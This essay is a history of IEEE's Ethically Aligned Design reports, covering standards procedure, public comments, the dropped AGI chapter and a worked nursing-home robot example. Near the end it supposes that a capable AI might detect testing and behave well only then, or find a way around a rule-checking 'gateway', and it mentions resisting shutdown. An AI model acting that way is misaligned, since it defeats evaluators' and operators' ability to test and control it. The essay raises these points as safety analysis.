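# IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design and the early response of professional bodies to AI risk

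## IEEE and the start of its AI ethics initiative in 2016

*Ethically Aligned Design* is a report on the ethics of artificial intelligence and robotics. It comes from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the world's largest association of engineers. IEEE's standards arm opened a programme on the subject in April 2016. The programme is usually called "the Global Initiative", though its full name has changed more than once. Its volunteers released two drafts of the report, Version 1 in December 2016 and Version 2 in December 2017, and a First Edition in March 2019.

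Most of the text deals with problems that AI systems already cause or soon could, such as loss of privacy and unclear legal responsibility. Both drafts, but not the First Edition, also had a chapter on machines that might one day match or far exceed human intelligence and how they could go wrong.

### What professional bodies can do

Three professional bodies (membership associations of practitioners) have a part in this history. IEEE covers electrical engineering, electronics and computing. It had over 400,000 members in more than 160 countries in 2016, according to Version 1 of the IEEE Global Initiative's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), and now has over 533,000 in more than 190. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is the main international society for computer scientists and programmers. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is the scientific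 society of AI researchers and by far the smallest of the three.

Professional bodies such as IEEE publish journals and hold conferences, which gives them some say over what counts as a respectable research topic. They cannot stop a company from building anything. Their codes of conduct bind only members, and the heaviest penalty is expulsion.

IEEE also runs a large standards operation, the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA). When it launched the Global Initiative, IEEE reported over 1,100 active standards and more than 500 in development. The most famous is 802.11, better known as Wi-Fi. Alan Winfield, a Bristol roboticist who joined the initiative in 2016, said on Robohub that Wi-Fi was part of the invitation's appeal.

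Following an IEEE standard is voluntary. IEEE SA's *IEEE Standards Development Process* (2022) distinguishes standards proper, which contain mandatory requirements, from recommended practices, which set out the procedures IEEE prefers, and guides, which describe alternatives without clearly recommending one. The requirements are mandatory only for those who claim to conform to the standard. Chipmakers have a commercial reason to follow the Wi-Fi standard, 802.11, because a chip that departs from it will not connect to other people's routers and so will not sell. Companies have a similar reason to follow an ethics standard only if regulators, customers or courts care whether they do.

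### How IEEE makes a standard

IEEE SA's *Globally Open Consensus-Driven Standards Development* (2026) outlines five stages in the process: ideation, proposal, drafting, voting, and publication with maintenance. The current rules for these stages are fairly demanding.

People with an idea for a standard must first persuade a standards committee, a standing body that oversees standards in its field, to take on the project. They then file a Project Authorization Request, which states the title, scope, purpose and need of the proposed standard. IEEE SA's *Initiating the Standards Development Process* states that "no work shall be done on the draft standard" until the IEEE SA Standards Board approves the request. Approval lasts four years, though the board can extend it.

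A working group then writes the draft, which typically takes six months to three years or more. In some groups each expert has a vote, while in others each organisation, such as a company, university or government agency, has one vote.

The draft next goes to a balloting group, which forms by open invitation. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* sets the rules for the group and its vote. Each balloter declares an interest, such as producer, user or general interest, and no category may make up more than a third of the group. At least 75% of members must return a ballot, fewer than 30% of the returned ballots may be abstentions, and 75% of the remaining votes must be in favour. Votes against without a comment are not counted. For example, if a group has 100 members, 75 return ballots and 15 of those abstain, 45 approvals from the remaining 60 are enough.

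The working group must make a reasonable attempt to resolve every negative vote that comes with a comment, and it must send any unresolved objection back to the whole balloting group with a written response. Anyone outside the group can also comment during a 60-day public review. A review committee then checks the result, the Standards Board votes, and IEEE publishes the standard, which stays active for ten years.

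The Global Initiative was an "Industry Connections" activity, not a standards project, so its report went through none of this. IEEE SA offers these activities to groups that see a need to work together, often "before they fully understand what form that collaboration should take", as IEEE SA's *Group Formation and Governance* puts it. The group files a proposal, two committees approve it, and the members can then hold workshops, write white papers or suggest new standards. Rudi Schubert, who directs the programme, told IEEE SA that "participants can do anything except standards". Under the programme's operations manual (IEEE SA, 2023), these activities may precede standards projects, "but they do not themselves develop IEEE standards". A standards committee, by contrast, supervises a project from the start and maintains the standard after publication.

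Version 1 of *Ethically Aligned Design* carries the notice "NOT AN IEEE STANDARD". According to its disclaimers, it is also not a code of conduct or a policy statement, and the members of a committee "may not have achieved final consensus" on what appears under their names. A chapter on superintelligence could therefore be added or removed without the 75% approval in a balanced ballot that an IEEE standard needs, so neither its addition nor its removal is good evidence of what IEEE's membership thought.

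### AI risk by 2016, and the terms of the debate

Many people and organisations were already discussing the risks and ethics of AI when IEEE started its initiative in 2016. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had voiced fears about AI that, according to Technology and Society, drew the attention of the mainstream press. AAAI had convened a panel on long-term AI futures in 2008 and held its first international workshop on AI and ethics in Austin, Texas, in January 2015. That same month, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, gathered AI researchers in Puerto Rico and issued an open letter on making AI "robust and beneficial". Governments then took up the subject, and by the end of 2016 the Global Initiative could thank the White House, a committee of the British House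 of Commons and the European Parliament, among others, for recent reports on AI or robotics. The British Standards Institute already had a guide to the ethical design of robots.

The word "risk" did not have the same meaning in all these documents. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs about as well as people across intellectual tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess or only reads X-rays. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. Both terms appear in the title of the chapter discussed here, "Safety and Beneficence of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)", or the AGI chapter for short.

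The committee that wrote the AGI chapter for Version 1 warned that unintended behaviour becomes "increasingly dangerous" as systems grow more capable, and compared the possible impact of future AI to that of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The chapter does not use the words "catastrophe" or "extinction", although Bostrom's book, one of its main references, discusses both at length.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its operators or society intend. It is a problem because a system optimises the objective its designers specified, which may differ from the one they had in mind, and this difference can do more harm as the system becomes more capable. A related term, corrigibility, means that a system accepts correction or shutdown by its operators.

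The word "aligned" in the report's title has a looser meaning. *Values By Design*, a 2016 conference talk by the initiative's chair, Raja Chatila, and its executive director, John Havens, used "human-aligned" to mean that designers should consider aspects of human wellbeing they might otherwise overlook. The Version 1 committee on embedding values used "alignment" to mean agreement between a system and the norms of the community it serves. A system could be aligned in that sense, being courteous and fair by local standards, and still resist being switched off.

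Long-term safety concerns systems that nobody had built in 2016 and harm that might be impossible to undo. The case for concern rested mostly on argument, with some early technical work on how learning systems misbehave. The ethics of present systems concerns harm from products already in use, such as a hiring program that marks down women or a crash after which nobody can establish who was at fault. Investigators can interview victims and examine records in these cases, and a lawyer or an engineer has some idea of where to start.

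The committee on general principles and the AGI committee both asked for transparency. The first wanted investigators to be able to trace the root cause of any harm an AI system does. The second wanted operators to understand a system's reasoning well enough to know that it would stay safe when it moved from a small test environment to the wider world. Much of the same research would serve both purposes.

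### The founding, 2015–2016

The work began with informal discussions. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a slide presentation by Newman, a senior director of IEEE SA, dates the first of them to late 2015. That October, Havens (2015) argued in a column for the news site Mashable that without "values-based standards" the biases of AI's manufacturers would define everyone's code of ethics, and that it was time to stop vilifying the AI community. Havens wrote about technology and wellbeing, and had earlier been a public relations executive and, for fifteen years, a professional actor.

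How he came to IEEE is a story told by Havens (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design*, a personal history that shares its title with the report. IEEE had invited him to speak about one of his books at South by Southwest, the festival in Austin. Eileen Lach, IEEE's general counsel and chief compliance officer, was in the audience. She introduced him to Konstantinos Karachalios, the managing director of IEEE SA, and Havens presented an early version of the idea that became the report. Lach and Karachalios had already been planning something along the same lines. By Havens's telling, Karachalios calls him "the catalyst", while Havens regards Karachalios as the reason the report exists. (It is a warm memoir by a participant, and generous with credit. Some goes to the Future of Life Institute, whose Puerto Rico conference Havens regards as the origin of the first AI code of ethics of its kind.)

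Chatila, who became chair, was a roboticist who directed the Institute of Intelligent Systems and Robotics in Paris and had been president of IEEE's Robotics and Automation Society in 2014 and 2015. Lach later reviewed all of Version 1 before its release. None of the four had made a career in long-term AI safety. Karachalios had the closest background, with a doctorate in nuclear reactor safety and experience working on French and German simulations of large nuclear accidents. The connection is easy to overstate, since he did not mention superintelligence in his own account of why IEEE SA started the initiative.

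IEEE announced the Global Initiative for Ethical Considerations in the Design of Autonomous Systems in April 2016. Anyone interested in the subject could join. Committees would propose standards projects and draft language for codes of conduct, and participants would first meet in person that August at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in The Hague. In the announcement, IEEE named fields it hoped to draw on, including robotics, machine learning and affective computing (systems that detect or imitate emotion). The list did not include AGI or superintelligence, but Ethically Aligned Design had a chapter on them eight months later.

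In IEEE Standards University's *Ethical Standards for AI/AS Development*, Karachalios gave two reasons for the launch. IEEE SA wanted to move beyond "both the fear and the uncritical admiration" that surrounded these technologies. It also wanted to show that aligning technology with ethical values would advance innovation "while diminishing fear in the process". Newman's slides make both points in almost the same words, so this was the official position rather than Karachalios's personal interpretation.

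The formula presents fear as something to reduce before anyone has asked how much of it is warranted. A person who took catastrophic risk seriously could still accept it, on the view that the honest way to reduce fear is to make the systems safe. In a background paper from around the time of Version 2, the IEEE Global Initiative replaced "fear" with "paranoia" in the first of the two aims. That wording is harder to accept on the same grounds, because paranoia is by definition unjustified. Yet Version 2 still contained the AGI chapter, so the initiative was warning about superintelligence while promising to get past paranoia about AI.

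### The dispute

Version 1 of Ethically Aligned Design covered AGI and superintelligence alongside other ethical issues in AI. Its eight main committees wrote eighty pages, seven of them on AGI and superintelligence. People disagree about whether combining these subjects in one engineering document strengthened or weakened attention to catastrophic risk.

An optimistic view is that those seven pages brought the subject to engineers who would never have opened Bostrom's book, under the name of IEEE, which had no reputation for alarmism and could turn a recommendation into a standard. A more pessimistic view is that an engineer or official could adopt the advice on privacy and law, conclude that the risks of AI were under control, and skip the one chapter whose problems had no ready solution. Others object that speculation about superintelligence did not belong in an engineering document and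 made the practical chapters less credible.

Much of this depends on factual questions: whether anyone acted on the AGI chapter, whether its recommendations reached the standards that followed, and whether worry about present harms reduces or increases worry about distant ones. The chapter's absence from the First Edition does not settle the matter, because someone who feared dilution will see it as the last step in that process, and someone who never wanted the chapter will see it as a correction.

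## How Ethically Aligned Design was drafted and revised, 2016–2019

Committees of volunteers wrote *Ethically Aligned Design*, with each committee responsible for a chapter on its own subject. Version 1 had eight chapters, covering general principles, embedding values in machines, methods for research and design, AGI and superintelligence, personal data, autonomous weapons, economics and humanitarian issues, and law.

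Each committee stated an "issue", explained the background and offered "candidate recommendations". The general principles committee, for instance, asked how to ensure that AI does not infringe human rights. It recommended new standards and regulatory bodies to oversee safety assurance and accident investigation, and a method for turning legal obligations into technical policy. The IEEE Global Initiative used the word "candidate" to show that the recommendations were not final.

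This method let eight groups write at the same time without first agreeing with one another, which made the report quick to produce. It also made a new subject easy to add, since a new committee could write another chapter. But it made the report less consistent, as commenters on both drafts pointed out.

### Version 1 and the first round of comments

Members met in The Hague at the end of August 2016. In a blog post that December, Alan Winfield, who co-chaired the general principles committee, wrote that they had done most of the work by phone, on "a very demanding timetable". He liked the mix of people, which included philosophers, lawyers, social scientists and diplomats as well as engineers, and guessed that about 40% were women ("should be 50% though!").

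IEEE published Version 1 on 13 December 2016, less than four months after the meeting in The Hague. The 136-page document had over a hundred contributors and contained more than eighty issues and candidate recommendations. IEEE presented it as a request for input, asking in its press release for comments by 6 March 2017 and promising to make them all public. The committees were to consider the comments at a meeting at the University of Texas at Austin on 5 and 6 June, and Version 2 was to follow in the autumn.

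People sent in over 200 pages of feedback, more than the length of the report itself. Two campaign groups were among the senders: Privacy International, which published its *Submission to the IEEE Global Initiative for Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence*, and ARTICLE 19, which defends freedom of expression. In Version 2's *Executive Summary*, IEEE admitted that it had meant to accept or review all the feedback directly, but that the response had "(happily) overwhelmed" it. Instead, Sara Mattingly-Jordan, a member of the initiative, wrote a separate report on the insights the comments had inspired. IEEE also set up a committee to write a glossary, because many commenters had asked for consistent definitions.

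### The Japanese workshops

Some of the most detailed criticism of Version 1 came from Japan. In April and May 2017 Arisa Ema and Katsue Nagakura organised workshops in Nagoya, Kyoto and Tokyo to collect Japanese views for the Austin meeting. Of the 44 participants, 23 were academics, about evenly split between computing and the humanities or social sciences, and the rest came from government, industry, the media and elsewhere. The organisers listed the comments side by side, without trying to merge them, in the IEEE Global AI Ethics Japan Committee's *IEEE Workshop in Japan 参加者からのコメント* (2017; the Japanese means "comments from participants").

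Several participants doubted that anyone would follow the report. An academic in computing said that engineers had no incentive even to help write it, and a public official thought industry would find it hard to adopt unless it was less strict. Participants from industry were more hopeful. One said that consultants find it easier to work with clients when a recognised framework exists. Another pointed out that a strict standard would favour any company whose technology could meet it.

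Others questioned the project's design. An official doubted that an effort relying on volunteers could last. People from industry and academia asked whom the recommendations addressed: individuals, companies, states or humanity as a whole. One academic asked whether writing a standard was compatible with respect for diversity, since standards exist to narrow it. The question was fair, because Ethically Aligned Design sought both global standards and respect for local norms. Another participant gave an example from engineering ethics, where IEEE already influences Japanese textbooks. American teaching encourages whistleblowing, which this participant thought impossible in Japan.

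The participants also disagreed about whether the AGI chapter deserved its place as the fourth of eight.

Two requests concerned the process. A journalist or other media participant wanted a list of the topics the initiative had discussed but left out of the eight chapters. An official asked the initiative to say which of the Japanese comments it had adopted or rejected, even if it could not answer each one. In Version 2, IEEE described general measures it had taken in response to the feedback as a whole, so anyone who had made a particular suggestion had to search the new draft for it.

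### The charge of Western bias

The IEEE Global Initiative acknowledged in Version 1 that most of its members came from North America and Europe. Many commenters then objected that the text had a "Western" outlook. IEEE agreed and said that this "makes sense" given who the first hundred members were.

By December 2017 the IEEE initiative had added members from China, Korea, Japan, Brazil, Mexico, Russia, Iran, Thailand and Israel, though it did not say how many came from each. It had also commissioned a report from newer members on AI ethics in their regions, created a committee on classical ethics to bring in other philosophical traditions, and supported members who translated the summary of Version 1 into other languages.

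The effect is visible in the introduction to each release. The Version 1 introduction mentions only one ethical tradition, Aristotle's, and uses his term *eudaimonia* (roughly, flourishing) for the goal of the whole report. The Version 2 introduction adds Kant, Shinto, Confucianism and the African philosophy of Ubuntu, and the First Edition adds the Chinese school of Mo. All three keep *eudaimonia* as the goal, so the newer traditions look more like additions to a Western framework than a replacement for it.

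Recruitment may have mattered more than the list of philosophies. Ema, who had organised the Japanese workshops, later helped lead the initiative's committee on global coordination. So did Pavel Gotovtsev of the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, who had sent comments on Version 2.

### Version 2 and its vocabulary

Version 2 came out in December 2017, a little later than planned. It added five chapters, on affective computing, classical ethics, policy, mixed reality (the blending of virtual and physical surroundings) and wellbeing. The number of issues and candidate recommendations rose to more than 120, according to the IEEE Global Initiative. Another 400 or more people had joined the working groups for the P7000 series, the standards projects that grew out of the initiative.

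| | Version 1 | Version 2 | First Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | December 2016 | December 2017 | March 2019 |
| Contributors | over 100 | over 250 | over 1,000 |
| Committee chapters | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| General principles | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Pages of comments received | over 200 | over 300 | no formal round |

(The jump to a thousand contributors is less dramatic than it looks, because that figure takes in people who edited or reviewed the text as well as those who wrote it.)

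By the release of Version 2, the initiative had changed its name twice in twenty months. The original name ended with "in the Design of Autonomous Systems". By the release of Version 1, that ending had changed to "in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems" (AI/AS). With Version 2, the initiative became the Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (A/IS).

IEEE explained that people can discuss technology that extends human intelligence or controls robots without using the term "artificial intelligence". It preferred A/IS because the phrase covered several fields, including machine learning and robotics, so the ethical advice would apply as widely as possible. The First Edition more bluntly called AI a "vague term". It acknowledged that "intelligence" and "autonomy" are also hard to define, and offered working definitions. A system counts as intelligent if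 it uses algorithms and data to deal with complex problems and can improve by evaluating its earlier decisions. It counts as autonomous in a given domain if it can do its tasks there despite changes in its environment. A spam filter that learns from its mistakes would probably meet both definitions.

The new vocabulary fitted the AGI chapter badly, since "artificial" is part of the name of its subject. In Version 2's summary, IEEE put the chapter under "Future Technology Concerns", together with weapons, affective computing and mixed reality. It also changed the heading to "Safety and Beneficence of Alleged Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)". Version 1 did not include "Alleged", which is an odd way to describe a chapter's own subject, and IEEE did not explain the addition.

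The mission statement also changed. In Version 1 the initiative aimed to educate, train and empower "every technologist", and Havens wrote in *Ethically Aligned Standards* (2017) that its mandate was to give technologists a pragmatic guide. Version 2 replaced "technologist" with "stakeholder". IEEE's note on terminology covers A/IS but not this change, and the definitions suggest that it made little difference. Version 1 defined a technologist as anyone involved in the research, design, manufacture or "messaging" of AI, including universities and corporations. The definition of a stakeholder was nearly the same but added governments. People who only use these systems, or who are denied a loan because of one, fit neither definition.

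### Who commented on Version 2

A notice from January 2018, *The IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2018), gave 12 March as the deadline for comments on Version 2. IEEE later extended it to 7 May. It then published the submissions in a collection of over 300 pages, changing only their fonts and spacing.

The list of senders in IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback* has 73 entries, and 16 are groups of students from the University of Virginia, 78 students in all. They were probably doing a class assignment, since several groups identify themselves as fourth-year engineering students and some of their submissions end with almost the same disclaimer.

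The remaining senders included Intel, the accountancy firm EY, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, ARTICLE 19 and the AI company GoodAI. There were also many academics, an adviser on AI policy to the Slovak government, a retired head of a nuclear reactor safety department in Stuttgart, and a faith and science forum from Ontario. Google, DeepMind, Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI are not on the list. The comments therefore show what interested outsiders thought of the draft, but give little evidence of the views of the companies most likely to build an AGI.

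Some commenters wanted more kinds of people involved. Karen Rivoire, a human resources specialist, asked for economists and anthropologists, and suggested that a single page of questions would change behaviour more effectively than a full report. Andrew McStay, who studies technology that detects emotions, asked IEEE to find a way to include the views of ordinary citizens.

Others wanted a means of enforcement. Ross Nippoldt, a software tester, argued that self-regulation had failed in banking, car manufacturing and pharmaceuticals, and asked for independent checks. James Isaak, a former president of the IEEE Computer Society, proposed a trademark for systems that comply with the ethical standards. Search engines could then favour those systems, and IEEE or the authorities could sue anyone who used the mark falsely. The forum from Ontario wanted an international body, perhaps under the United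 Nations, to regulate the technology.

Emil Vlad gave practical engineering advice in eighteen numbered comments. In one, on the principle that a system should be "fail-safe", Vlad pointed out that shutting down is not always safe. An aircraft's flight management system has to keep working in a reduced mode, because a complete stop could cause an accident. Marc Böhlen, a professor at the University at Buffalo, proposed a public database of AI failures, with the fatal Tesla crash of May 2016 as the first case. Böhlen also thought that designers of AGI should treat the ethical problems of current systems as a "training ground", which is close to the optimistic case for covering both subjects in one report.

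The students' comments were often sharper than one might expect from coursework. One group objected to a passage in which the committee on embedding values treated laws as an easy source of norms for machines. The group pointed out that laws can be unjust and cited the laws of slavery. Another group asked who would own a human consciousness stored on a computer, and whether criminals should be barred from storing theirs.

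ARTICLE 19 made the most serious complaint about the report as a whole, arguing that its goals varied from committee to committee and in places contradicted one another. Version 2 called for respect for human rights and also for "well-being" as a measure of success, yet a government can pursue well-being indicators at the expense of rights. The personal data committee had proposed rethinking human rights for the digital world, although the United Nations had confirmed in 2012 that the same rights apply online as offline. ARTICLE 19 wanted human rights to be the minimum standard throughout. Committees writing separate chapters could hardly avoid such inconsistencies, and only an editor with authority over all the committees could resolve them.

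### Who decided on the final text

In Version 2, IEEE announced that representatives of all the committees and of the P7000 working groups would form an organising committee for the final edition. It would set criteria for the committees to use in voting on each candidate recommendation, under a procedure based on IEEE SA's consensus rules. IEEE also thought it "very likely" that the final edition would be organised by themes or principles instead of having a separate section for each committee.

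The First Edition, released in March 2019, was still divided into chapters by committee, and some chapters had grown a great deal. The law chapter went from six pages in Version 1 to 71. The committees' proposals were now called simply "recommendations", but in its account of the process, the IEEE Global Initiative described "a vetting process" within the community and did not mention a vote. Reviewers considered how mature each chapter was and whether it was consistent with the other chapters and with IEEE's existing policy statements. They also considered IEEE's need to stay neutral, "and thus credible", in areas where it might later become active.

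The account does not make clear who these reviewers were. There was an editing committee, led by Karen Bartleson and by Eileen Lach, who had read both drafts in full before their release. It is unknown how much the committee could cut.

IEEE had final approval over whole chapters. The First Edition left out three chapters from Version 2, including the one on AGI, "for timing reasons". The Global Initiative wrote that they could still appear in the First Edition or elsewhere once they had completed their review and "been accepted by IEEE". A committee could put more or less what it wanted into a draft, but it needed IEEE's approval to get it into the final edition. The tests of maturity and neutrality left the reviewers a good deal of discretion. The neutrality test could easily count against a chapter on a disputed subject, though the account does not say that it did for any of these three.

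The Board of Governors of IEEE SA then passed a resolution supporting the First Edition. It praised the "extraordinary consensus" the initiative had reached in less than three years and offered the document to businesses, governments and the public for guidance.

### What standing the text has

Version 2 of *Ethically Aligned Design* kept the disclaimer that it was not an IEEE policy statement. ARTICLE 19 noticed this and asked to be told if IEEE ever meant to turn the work into an official guideline. IEEE SA replied in an editorial note printed under the question that the report was "in fact an official IEEE document", because an approved IEEE SA programme had produced it, but that it was not an approved position statement of IEEE as a whole.

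"Official" here means only that the report came out of an authorised activity, so IEEE could publish it without agreeing with its contents.

The Board of Governors went further in its 2019 resolution, which "endorses" the First Edition. But that board governs only IEEE SA, the standards arm, not IEEE itself. The IEEE Global Initiative kept a disclaimer that the views in the text do not necessarily reflect IEEE's official policy or position, and added that the process did not necessarily incorporate every comment or represent every contributor's views.

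The First Edition is not legally binding, and IEEE disclaims liability for any harm that results from following it. The licence allows anyone to copy and adapt the text for non-commercial purposes if they credit the source. IEEE expected some of the content to enter its formal standards process later.

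## The initiative's own case: ethics as part of ordinary engineering

The leaders of the Global Initiative wanted engineers to treat ethics as part of the job, like cost and reliability, instead of leaving it for a regulator or a philosopher to raise once a product is on sale. Chatila, Havens, Karachalios and Winfield each argued for parts of this view, and the committees supplied much of the detail. None of the four set it out as a single argument, but put together it goes roughly like this:

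1. Every AI system carries choices about values, and its designers make those choices whether or not they notice.
2. Much of the harm from AI comes from these choices, and it is easier to prevent before anyone builds the system than to repair afterwards.
3. Good character and a general code of ethics do not tell an engineer how to choose. That takes principles, methods and eventually standards.
4. All of this applies to a chatbot, a driverless car and a far more capable machine of the future, so one framework can cover them all.

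### Why ethics should begin with design

The claim about hidden choices comes mainly from the committee on research and design methods, which Chatila co-chaired. In Version 1 of the IEEE Global Initiative's report, that committee complained that engineers "too often fail to discern the ethical decisions" in technical work, or else treat ethics as one more technical problem. The committee on embedding values gave examples. A face recognition system trained only on white faces may fail on everyone else, even if nobody on the team wanted that. A robot's designers also decide, perhaps without thinking about it, whether it can recognise a person who is missing an arm.

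Karachalios wrote for IEEE Standards University that building first and thinking about the harm later "may take humanity to places where nobody wants to go". IEEE had had a code of ethics for decades, but he thought technologists also needed a more rigorous way to find out what their users value. He wanted standards to make this "upstream analysis" routine.

Such methods already existed. *An Empirical Evaluation of the RESOLVEDD-Strategy* (2019) traces the effort to bring ethics into software design back more than 30 years. It mentions Value Sensitive Design, which takes account of human values throughout the design of a system, and a version of it for care robots. IEEE could offer international reach, whereas most earlier ethics initiatives, as Winfield pointed out, had been national. Its P7000 project, which became the standard IEEE 7000, would also turn the method into a formal process.

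The initiative's case is weakest where engineers cannot refuse a design, because a design method then does little to help them. Havens raised this problem himself in Ariel Conn's *John C. Havens Interview* (2017), published by the Future of Life Institute. He said that engineers often receive blueprints and an order to build, and that they can blow the whistle or quit if they have moral reservations. He therefore wanted the whole organisation, including shareholders, to bear responsibility. Adrian Colyer (2017), who discussed Version 1 on the computer science blog *The Morning Paper*, doubted that market forces would lead to good outcomes and thought that laws would have to supply "some kind of stick". The initiative did call for regulatory bodies as well as better design, so it was not relying on engineers alone.

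### From four principles to eight

*General Principles*, the Version 1 chapter from Winfield's committee, is the most widely applicable part of IEEE's report. Its four principles are intended for "all types" of AI, from driverless cars to chatbots.

To see what the First Edition's eight principles require, suppose a nursing home buys a robot that checks on residents at night.

| First Edition principle | Nearest thing in Version 1 | What it requires of the night robot |
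|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Human benefit | The robot respects residents' dignity and privacy, and staff can always overrule it |
| Well-being | The goal of the whole report | Residents' lives get better, beyond having fewer falls |
| Data agency | A chapter on personal data | Residents control who sees what the robot records |
| Effectiveness | None | The maker gives evidence of how many falls it detects and misses |
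| Transparency | Transparency | A resident can find out why it opened the door |
| Accountability | Responsibility | Records show who is legally responsible for it |
| Awareness of misuse | Education and awareness | The maker guards against hackers and prying relatives |
| Competence | None | Nurses know enough about it to question its decisions |

The additions mostly give duties to the people who make and use the systems. On misuse, Version 1 recommended only educating the public and the police. The First Edition kept that recommendation but put another before it, that creators design systems to leave less opportunity for misuse. The competence principle addresses the problem that operators who get used to an algorithm's decisions become less likely, and perhaps less able, to question them.

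The wording on safety changed too. Version 1's first principle required AI to be "verifiably safe and secure" throughout its operational lifetime. In its principle on human rights, the First Edition replaces this requirement with the statement that systems should always be "subordinate to human judgment and control". Either sentence would fit a text on superintelligence, but in the nursing home the new one means that a nurse can stop the robot.

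Havens commented to Conn on the 23 Asilomar Principles, which came out of a Future of Life Institute conference in 2017. One of them calls for AI to be safe and secure, "and verifiably so where applicable and feasible". Havens said "verifiably so" was the best part, because two people who disagree about what "safe" means can still go through the same checklist and see what is missing. He would have cut "where applicable and feasible", since any company could use those words as an excuse.

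### Well-being as the measure of success

Under the First Edition's second principle, creators should adopt human well-being as "a primary success criterion". Companies and governments usually judge AI by profit, economic growth and the absence of accidents. The IEEE Global Initiative argued that a product can be legal, profitable and safe to use but still damage people's mental health, their sense of themselves or their ability to reach their goals.

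Havens treated much of this as part of safety. He told Conn that a driverless car must not run people over, but that he would also choose a car whose maker could prove that it did not harvest data on his face and eye movements. He suggested measuring well-being with ten indicators from existing sources, such as the Better Life Index of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), and trying to raise them. A company could then use the results to explain what it meant by benefiting humanity.

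This helps by making a vague promise easier to check. But the Better Life Index compares whole countries, so it is too broad to measure the effect of a night robot in one nursing home. The home would have to measure its own residents' sleep, loneliness and sense of control, and work out how much of any change was due to the robot. It would also have to decide what to do if sleep improved but loneliness got worse.

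### Embedding a community's norms

The committee on embedding values tried to describe how a machine could behave ethically. It focused on norms because nobody knew how to build a computational structure that corresponds to a value such as fairness. A norm is an instruction to act in a certain way in a certain context, and researchers can observe people following it. The First Edition gives the example of not standing too close to people, which a programmer can implement once someone has measured how close is too close. The committee assumed that a machine with a community's whole network of norms would also reflect the community's values.

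Its method is to identify a community's norms, implement them in the machine, and then evaluate the result. One resident of the nursing home might tell the robot to stay out of her bathroom. If the robot hears a thud behind the door at night, calls out and gets no answer, its duty to respect her privacy conflicts with its duty to keep her safe.

Researchers would first have to find out what people in the home expect. They would watch how nurses handle closed doors, and ask residents, relatives and staff what the robot should do. They could not rely on the staff alone, because the IEEE Global Initiative wanted the norms to represent vulnerable groups as well as dominant ones. They would also ask which norm should take priority when two conflict, and whether the answer differs for a robot and a nurse. The answers can be surprising. The committee cited an Open Roboethics poll on whether a care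 robot should bring an alcoholic a drink, and respondents said it depends on who owns the robot.

Suppose that most people, including most of those who value their privacy, say that the robot should knock, wait and then get help. Engineers then have to turn this into software. They specify how many seconds the robot waits. They also let signs of serious injury override the request for privacy, but only as far as necessary, so the robot alerts a nurse before it opens the door and does not send anyone video.

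The engineers could write all this as explicit rules, which cannot adapt, or let the robot learn from people's reactions, which may teach it something nobody wanted. The IEEE Global Initiative also described hybrids, in which a learning system proposes an action and a separate "gateway" checks it against strict rules. If the learning system proposed filming the bathroom, the gateway would block it. The committee wanted the gateway to be simple enough to understand, secure against intruders and unable to change its own settings while running. After a violation, the gateway should safely shut the robot down or limit what the robot can do.

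The robot then has to pass tests, ideally in a mock-up of the home with real residents. Testers might stage a fall, drop a shampoo bottle, or have somebody pretend to be a worried son who wants to see video. They should also look for bias. A resident who is hard of hearing will often not answer, so the robot might invade her privacy more than anyone else's, even if none of its rules mention deafness. The IEEE Global Initiative noted that a sample of scenarios gives weaker evidence than a mathematical proof covering all of the system's allowed behaviour, and said evaluators should state which kind of evidence they have.

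The home would repeat these steps as its residents and their expectations change. The robot could learn a new norm by observing people, asking when it is unsure, or responding to complaints, but its designers would have to tell people about the change.

### Two kinds of alignment

If the robot passes, it is "aligned" in the committee's sense, because its behaviour fits the norms of the home. In Version 1, however, the IEEE Global Initiative suggested that "compatibility" might be a better goal, since alignment implies similarity and people do not want machines to have exactly the same norms as they do. For instance, people might expect a machine to destroy itself to save a person, but they would not ask that of a nurse.

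Alignment in the technical sense concerns a system's goals. *Towards an unanimous international regulatory body for responsible use of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) mentions one early model, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In this model, a person and a robot play a game in which both do well only if the person's wishes are met. The robot does not know those wishes at the start and has to infer them from the person's behaviour. The IEEE committee instead took the robot's purpose as given and asked how the robot should behave while carrying it out.

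Tests of behaviour may be enough for a night robot, but they are less reassuring for a much more capable system, which might detect that it was being tested and follow the norms for that reason. A very capable system could also find actions that no community has a norm about because nobody has ever been able to take them. The committee partly anticipated this problem, expecting machines to meet situations that their initial norms did not clearly cover. The gateway is its nearest equivalent to a technical safety mechanism, but it only works if the learning system cannot find a way around it.

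### Why one framework seemed enough

In Version 1, the IEEE Global Initiative's embedding committee listed "machine ethics", "value alignment", "safe AI" and "friendly AI" as names for one emerging field. It added that progress in building moral machines "may well determine the safety and trustworthiness" of increasingly autonomous systems. *Towards an unanimous international regulatory body* similarly describes a solution to value alignment as important for humanity's long-term future and useful for designing AI systems now.

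Some of the tools are also the same. Under the accountability principle, creators should register a system's optimisation goals and reward functions, along with its training data and intended use. An investigator could use that record after an accident in a nursing home, and a safety researcher could use it to check whether a system was pursuing the goal its designers intended. Karachalios's advice to think before building also matches the AGI chapter's warning that safety may be hard to add later.

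The committees also shared members. The IEEE Global Initiative listed Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-chaired the AGI committee, as a member of the embedding committee. The embedding committee also included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and the General Principles committee included Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. At least some people who worried about catastrophic risk thought the general chapters were worth working on.

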